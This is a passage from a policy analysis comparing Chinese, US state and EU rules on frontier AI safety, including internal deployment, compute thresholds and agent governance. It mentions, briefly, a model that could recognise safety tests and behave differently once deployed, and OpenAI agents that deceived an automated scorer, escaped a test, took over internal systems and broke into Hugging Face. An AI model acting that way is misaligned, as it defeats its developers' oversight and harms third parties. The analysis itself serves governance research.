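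TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety testing. This affects both Chinese filings and Western capability thresholds, which depend on test results. A model that recognised the filing test could answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and behave differently once it had users. A larger question bank would not help much, so testers would also have to observe the model when it had no sign that it was being tested.

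Unlike the Interim Measures, the framework addresses developers as a separate group. One of its principles is to set out the separate safety responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users. Chapter 5 gives guidelines for each stage, and section 5.1 covers the research and development of models and algorithms, so the framework's intended audience includes laboratories that never open a public service. Section 5.1 takes up about two pages of the 48-page Chinese text, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by Chinese state radio, the framework asks companies to build safety requirements into every step from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal.

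The appendix on agents is more specific. According to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, it calls for giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and for human approval of high-risk operations. It also calls for operators to revoke a retired agent's credentials and stop any processes it left running. Several of these measures are directly relevant to the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a shared login and material that earlier agents had left behind.

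The framework grades risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. OhmyNews reports that there are five levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will come later. Suppose the Shanghai company has a prototype that is very good at hacking and that ten employees use for research. The prototype would rank high on intelligence, low on scale and probably low on setting, so its grade would depend on how much weight intelligence gets. Under a Western safety framework, its hacking ability alone can cross a threshold. The Chinese criteria are much better suited to a medical chatbot with millions of users than to a dangerous model with few users.

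TC260 fairly summarises the trade-off between closed and open models without favouring either. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them, users can't adjust them, and they may misclassify a situation, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the July attack. With an open model, others can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

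The new edition also sets "red lines" for downloading and using open models, according to the interviewer in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from the state broadcaster CCTV reprinted by 华侨网. Prohibitions on downloading and use apply to the people who download or use a model, but the most important decision for Kimi K3 was Moonshot's choice to publish it.

The framework's list of risks is much wider than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. TC260 includes bias, emotional dependence on robots, and the danger that other countries' export controls will cut off supplies of chips and software. (China's ministries proposed export licences for AI models a month later.) OhmyNews adds "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. A developer can use such a list to check for omissions, but it gives severe risks less prominence than a document that covers only those.

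### Guidance as a yardstick

The framework is not mandatory. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China's foreign ministry spokesman said that it sets out recommendations, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in the CCTV interview that it is not binding, but argued that regulators can use it as a yardstick for the companies they supervise and that companies which follow it will earn more trust from their customers.

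TC260-003, the 2024 document behind the filing tests, was not mandatory either. Jia Kai, who studies public administration at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that it gave the authorities an important reference for judging how safe a service was. He added that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it.

But TC260-003 was backed by Article 17's filing requirement, so officials had a chatbot to assess before each launch. Companies have no similar obligation to submit research projects or internal models. The yardstick argument is therefore fairly convincing for a company that runs a public service, because officials already examine it, but weak for a laboratory without one, because no one has a regular occasion to assess it.

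After an accident, regulators or judges could use the framework to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Chinese courts already consider similar questions about AI services. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, describes a copyright case over the character Ultraman in which a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform may be liable if it profits from infringements and has no reasonable measures to review and manage them. Applying this reasoning to an escaped prototype would be new, and it would help only after the damage was done. Still, a company that expected to lose such a case would have a reason to follow the guidance in advance.

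Officials also lack some of the tests they would need to check AI systems. In a 央广网 report, Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped write the framework, describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, says regular professional testing is still missing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Without such tests, spot checks for these problems would mostly be reviews of company documents.

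Guidance can also turn into binding rules. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which in turn shape the industry rules that companies apply. Legal 500 also says that the earlier editions influenced later measures and standards. For severe risks, the record is mixed. The first edition, published in September 2024, included a loss-of-control scenario, but the national standard for chatbots issued in April 2025 left out even the brief warning about self-copying AI that TC260-003 had contained. The outcome may be different for agents, because a mandatory standard for them is already being prepared.

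### Ethics review

Ethics review is the Chinese instrument with the clearest legal force before a release. The Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Review and Services took effect on a trial basis in March 2026. Legal 500 calls them China's first nationwide system of AI ethics review and says they replace general principles that had no means of enforcement.

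The review has two tiers. Organisations must set up an internal ethics committee, which reviews most AI activities. Certain high-risk activities may also need a review by outside experts. Legal 500 gives three examples:

- AI systems that can influence human behaviour
- models with a significant effect on public opinion
- highly autonomous AI in settings where safety is critical

There is also a national registration platform, a database of experts and a network of service centres.

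An AI activity triggers the measures, and Legal 500's account does not limit such activity to services for the public. A research project could therefore need a review long before anyone outside the organisation used the result, or even if nobody ever did. This makes the measures the strongest counterexample to the view that Chinese rules do not regulate research. They apply to universities and companies whether or not those have published a safety framework. It is less clear how far they cover routine work, for instance whether a company needs a new review for every large training run.

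The Shanghai company's hacking prototype is not aimed at influencing people or public opinion. It is highly autonomous, but the company would probably deny that a sealed test is a safety-critical setting. The company's own committee would then decide, and its members might know much more about discrimination and medical ethics than about sandboxes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also made up of insiders, but OpenAI could abolish it by changing its own framework, whereas Chinese law requires the company to have a committee.

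If officials listed dangerous cyber or biological abilities among the high-risk activities, outside experts would have to review a prototype with those abilities before the company continued developing it. This would be one of the simplest changes to existing Chinese rules, since the committees, the platform and the experts already exist.

### The Cybersecurity Law, agents and the planned standards

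The 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law has a higher legal rank than any of these measures but is less demanding. Its new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, so a laboratory can't break it. Legal 500 concludes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies but gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules.

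The state can act on the article without imposing duties on anyone, for example by testing models itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. The institute evaluated 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. Chinese institutions can therefore measure this danger, even though the filing does not require developers to.

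The policy on agents, whose title translates roughly as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents", dates from 8 May 2026. Besides the duty to detect and block improper behaviour, it asks developers to guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, and to leave the final decision to the user. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call it a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. In their analysis, a company whose agent does harm faces penalties and claims under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, personal data, contracts and torts. Much like Framework 3.0, then, the policy describes good conduct but relies on other laws for sanctions. Its emphasis on application and users also fits products better than experiments.

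A mandatory national standard, unlike the recommended one for chatbots, would be legally binding in the area it specified, as Legal 500 explains. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that a mandatory standard for agent safety would be the first in the world. It might work like the existing mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, which supplies the technical details for a labelling regulation. If the agent standard is similarly attached to a regulation on services, it may not apply to laboratories.

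In early November China's economic planner announced a broader plan. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, describes safety standards for the whole life of AI systems and laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably affect. It gives no text or timetable for the rules and does not specify which parts would be binding.

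The plan would close much of the gap in Article 2 if "development" includes training and testing a model that only the company's staff will use. It would add far less if the word covers only the work that leads up to a product launch, because the filing already involves checks of training data and of the finished model. A general AI law could settle which meaning applies. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law with special duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk AI activities, but it has no legal effect.

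### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese organisations have also written voluntary rules that resemble Western safety frameworks. The closest is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain that it sets two kinds of limit. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model approaching one needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on release or further development.

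The limits concern cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, among other dangers. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it lowers the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. Developers are to test for this with two public benchmarks of biological knowledge, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These benchmarks are easy to run and compare, but a high score shows only that a model has knowledge and does not establish that a novice could use it to make a harmful agent.

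The framework covers research. It recommends predicting a model's abilities before training starts, using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance), then assessing the model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Its coverage of internal use is less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' account, no separate check applies when staff start using a model that the company does not plan to release. As with OpenAI's framework, coverage would depend largely on whether the company treated that use as deployment.

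The larger weakness is that few developers, if any, seem to have adopted the Shanghai document, which is offered as an example for others to follow. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and apparently none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A company could use the Shanghai document privately, but then outsiders could not hold the company to the red lines.

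More companies have signed the industry's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, did so in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to test models throughout their lifecycle, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Five new companies signed this version.

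The first promise takes effect at publication, like the Interim Measures, so it never applies to a model that stays inside the company. The second is wider, since a model has a lifecycle whether or not the company releases it. A signatory could reasonably read it as covering internal models, but the commitments do not set thresholds, require a company to act when a test goes badly, or require it to publish the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing what it found. That is more than the filing requires, and it suggests that at least one leading developer takes these risks seriously. But the governments and companies that Vapor Panda attacked with a DeepSeek model in October 2026 could not have known what the tests had shown.

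Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make catastrophic-risk evaluations compulsory and to require the leading developers to keep safety frameworks. They argue that this would fit how China already prepares for disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese emergency law starts with prevention and early warning. Capability thresholds could provide that early warning. TC260 has already written emergency guidelines for generative AI, which set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, but they apply to service providers.

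The analogy is imperfect because authorities can observe an earthquake or an epidemic themselves, whereas the first sign of a dangerous model is usually a test result or a log inside the company that built it. Early warning would therefore also require a duty to report, including for laboratories that offer no public service.

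## Developers without a framework: California's SB 53 and similar laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to write a safety framework, follow it, and report on models they use only internally. Before such laws, a developer could avoid a framework's duties by not writing one.

### Which developers have no framework

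In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers and found no published framework at four of them: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and the French company Mistral. It used public documents up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the survey, which gave it a chance to point to a framework.

The evidence is strongest for Z.ai and Mistral, because both were on METR's December 2025 list of Seoul signatories without a framework. METR doesn't count every governance document as a framework. IBM, for example, had summarised its AI governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. Both checks covered only public documents, and neither would show a framework published after 3 June 2026.

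On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI, which has one, a D, only slightly better than the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. They found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its model release decisions. The Institute attributes the two Chinese companies' grades largely to the rules China imposes on them, and it calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". The criticism is fair on severe risks, since the Chinese filing tests hardly cover them.

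### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 sorts developers by computing power and revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training one. The FLOP count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold after the main training run. For example, a main run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26.

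A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. It must:

- publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them
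- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- let safety staff report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use
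- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it includes risks that don't come from customers.

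Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This plainly covers an API, and it also fits published weights, which others can copy and modify. SB 53 is therefore much clearer than the Interim Measures about whether publishing weights brings duties. The definition does not require the third party to be in California.

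Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

Under SB 53, each developer decides how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to act, and which safeguards to use. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found many voluntary commitments too vague for outsiders to check, and a court would face the same difficulty.

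A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the framework that California can enforce. If so, Anthropic could narrow a promise in the policy, as it did with its promise to pause, without changing its legal duties.

### Three developers under SB 53

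A San Francisco company that had $10 billion in revenue last year becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its framework must cover the model and describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it sells access to the model, and again if it later releases a substantially modified version.

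If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish a report on it. The state still gets the summaries on internal use, but they are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The public would know what the framework says about internal models in general, but not what the company found about this one.

OpenAI's July incident shows that the duty to report incidents may add little. A "critical safety incident" can be a theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries and far less than catastrophic damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the July agents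 were deceiving only an automated scorer. A regulator could answer that the agents had also subverted the company's controls, since they had taken over its internal systems.

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It has raised $2 billion and had $40 million in revenue last year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It needs no framework, risk assessment or summaries on internal use. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, it doesn't have to publish the short report either, because it hasn't deployed the model.

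If the start-up's revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer at the beginning of 2028. It would become one sooner if a company with enough revenue bought control of it, but normally not if that company held only a minority stake.

An earlier text of New York's law, from the New York State Senate, had a test that would have suited this case better. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million for frontier models in total. At 10^15 operations a second, the peak speed of an H100 chip, the start-up's training run would take about 42 million chip-hours. That would cost about $125 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour, and real runs take longer because chips rarely work at peak speed. The start-up would therefore have met both thresholds even with almost no customers.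 Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold, $1 billion a year on research and development, would cover the start-up only if it spent its money much faster.

Suppose the Shanghai company has $1 billion in revenue and trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the largest Chinese training runs. It would meet SB 53's revenue test but fall below the compute threshold for a frontier developer, so the law would give it no duties, even if Californians used its chatbot or downloaded its weights. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it.

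The laws of California, New York and Illinois would apply to a Chinese company if its next model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. The company would have to publish a safety framework, which no Chinese rule requires. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States would be hard, but a company that sells to American businesses might comply to keep its customers.

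A company that downloads a large open model and retrains it slightly also has few duties. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use. Under that definition, a firm that strips the safeguards from somebody else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with a little extra training does not become a frontier developer, although the result may be more dangerous than the original.

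### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She had signed an earlier version the previous December on condition that lawmakers change it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's, and that the compromise kept several of the bill's original provisions.

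Illinois followed on 6 July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Both laws keep California's two tests, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, so the start-up and the Shanghai company would not have to write a framework in any of the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate nationwide, but that standard requires nothing of developers below the tests.

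The three laws do differ on which activities count:

- **Location.** The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that staff use only in San Francisco is outside it, however powerful it is.
- **Universities.** New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. California has no such exemption, but its revenue test would exclude a university research group with little income. A large university with more than $500 million in income might have to argue about what "gross revenues" means.
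- **Registration.** New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company and its owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed contains a similar duty.
- **Research partners.** In California, giving a model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The Senate's version in Illinois adds research to this exception.

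Small differences in wording may also matter. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This gives a New York regulator a better basis for rejecting a vague framework.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the registration and whistleblower provisions start on the same day, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028.

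### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers developers that fall below the American tests if they place a general-purpose model on the Union's market. Its rules for these models have applied since August 2025, wherever the provider is based and whatever its revenue. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold, and a provider can try to show that a model above it does not have such risk.

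The results for the three examples are different under the EU AI Act. The San Francisco laboratory, the start-up and the Shanghai company would all have to assess and reduce systemic risks if they offered their models in Europe. The Shanghai company trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the Act's threshold. The Act would not apply to that model if the company served only users in China.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
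|---|---|---|
| Who must manage severe risks | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Training | Covered once a run above the threshold starts | Research and development before release are mostly exempt; the Code covers earlier stages |
| Internal use | Framework and confidential summaries | Covered in some cases, through "own use" |
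| Published weights | A form of deployment | A form of placing on the market, with lighter duties for some open models |
| Developer based abroad | Covered if the model is available in the state | Covered if the model is on the Union's market |

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. A test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from would probably fall under the first exclusion if the developer ran it on an unreleased prototype in Europe.

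Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. OpenAI's gpt-oss, trained with at most 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and released under a standard open-source licence, would probably qualify. Kimi K3 might not, because Moonshot's licence has conditions for large commercial users. Article 2(12) separately exempts many open-source AI systems from the Act, but not those in its high-risk or prohibited categories.

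Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the Union. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this can cover internal deployment. The Act's rules for models depend on a model being placed on the market, so Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the preamble. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since companies usually connect internal models to tools and other software, they conclude that most of the models companies use operationally would be covered.

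The same recital weakens this conclusion. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that its agents only help its researchers, and the Commission could reply that those agents build the next product. The Act does not settle who would be right. The definition also concerns use in the Union, so agents that work only in San Francisco or Shanghai would probably fall outside it anyway.

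The Act's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The signatories in August 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer had signed.

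Mistral's signature is consistent with the finding that it has no published framework. The Code commits signatories whose models have systemic risk to write a "Safety and Security Framework" for the regulators. If Mistral has such a model, European officials may have seen a framework that the Future of Life Institute could not.

### Kwon and Casper's analysis of internal use

Kwon and Casper, of MIT, compared four sets of rules from 2025: the EU AI Act with its Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They read each legal text for three gaps through which internal models could escape oversight. This method shows what the texts allow but not how companies and regulators behave under them, and in January 2026 there was hardly any practice to study.

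1. **Unclear scope.** A law may exempt research, define deployment as release to outsiders, or use a term that leaves companies to decide when internal use counts.
2. **Checks at fixed points.** A company might assess a model in January and then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the assessment could describe a system that no longer exists, although no single change was large enough to require a new one.
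3. **Missing information.** A public chatbot has users, reviewers and competitors who notice its faults. An internal model has none of these, so a regulator may not know that it exists. The regulator may need facts about the model to establish that the law applies, and yet have no power to demand those facts until it has done so.

| Rules | Scope | Checks over time | Information for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
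| EU AI Act and Code | Probably covers own use, except systems solely for scientific research | New assessment after a material change, which the provider judges | Detailed reports only for models on the market; a general framework and incident reports for others |
| SB 53 | Covers internal use, but "extensively" has no definition | Summaries every quarter and a yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries without the test data; whistleblower protection; no register |
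| RAISE Act | As in California, but limited to New York | As in California | Summaries, faster incident reports and a register of developers; no whistleblower protection |
| Federal bill | No enforcement before release | Yearly updates to Congress | Power to demand code, data and weights, but only from developers it knows about |

The federal bill shows the circular problem most clearly. It would require every covered developer to hand over a model's weights on request, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing a noncompliant model. A company that never planned a release would lose little by ignoring a request.

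Most of these findings hold for the final state laws. None of the three texts defines "extensive" internal use, so it is unclear, as with OpenAI's phrase "large-scale internal deployment," whether to count the staff or the agents.

But that ambiguity matters less than the comparison suggests, because the duty to send summaries does not contain the word "extensively". It covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", and the framework must describe how the company makes such assessments. A company that read "extensively" narrowly could skip a formal review before its staff started relying on a model, but it would still have to send the state a summary of any assessment it made. It could avoid the duty more easily by rarely assessing its internal models.

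California's law sets a three-month interval for these summaries, but a developer can switch to another "reasonable schedule" of its own choosing if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under New York's text, the regulator must agree to a different schedule. With either law, a summary could reach officials long after an incident like July's, in which agents took three days to go from regaining internet access to breaking into Hugging Face.

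Kwon and Casper also found no independent check of what companies report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and that remains true of both. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed, partly fills this gap by having an auditor check compliance with the whole section that contains both the framework and the summaries on internal use. The auditor would get unredacted documents, could have no financial interest in the developer, and would have to describe any material deviation. An auditor could discover that a company had promised to assess internal models and had not done so. But the auditor would judge each company against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

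Registration supplies only some of the missing information. New York will publish the names of the large developers that file statements, but the statements don't list their models. Registration also depends on a company recognising that it meets both the revenue and computing power tests. Officials could estimate a public company's revenue from its accounts, but usually only the people who trained an unreleased model, and perhaps their cloud provider, know how much computing power it used.

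### Should the law depend on training compute?

A compute threshold is a simple way to spare small firms. Writing a framework, testing for weapons risks and paying an auditor take specialists and money that a ten-person company may not have, and most models could not cause a catastrophe. California's legislature explained its threshold by writing that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

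Developers can also apply the test before a training run, because they have to budget for computing power and so know whether they will pass 10^26 FLOP. They cannot be as sure beforehand whether the finished model will help a novice make a weapon. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would require some testing of every model to find out which ones it covered, and a developer could avoid coverage by testing a model badly.

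The computing power used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to what it can do. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example. Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model behind the attacks of October 2026 are more recent ones, and both took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to available estimates.

Better training methods make this worse every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. A developer could then build an equally capable model below the American threshold within a year and below the European one within three. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, can shorten these times further. The earlier New York text defined distillation, but the final act does not mention it.

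A fixed compute threshold will cover more and more developers. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by 2030 standards. The law could then apply to companies well behind the leaders while exempting a highly capable model trained with less compute.

California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

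The European approach works better because its threshold is lower and officials can add a model because of its abilities. But it requires a regulator that can judge those abilities, and the regulator may do so only after the weights are public. A two-stage rule could reduce the cost for small firms by requiring a short set of tests for severe risks above a low compute threshold, and the full duties only for models that show dangerous abilities. These tests can miss abilities that a developer does not try hard to draw out, so someone other than the developer would have to check a sample.

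The revenue test is harder to defend than the compute test. A company that can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP can afford to write a framework, and low revenue doesn't make its model safer. Revenue does show whether a company could pay for yearly audits over a long period, but New York's abandoned spending test would have measured that about as well without exempting start-ups that train such models.

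SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. A spending test lets developers predict this fairly well, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They can look up a listed company's revenue, but to find out how much computing power a private start-up had bought, they would often have to ask the start-up or the company that rents it chips.
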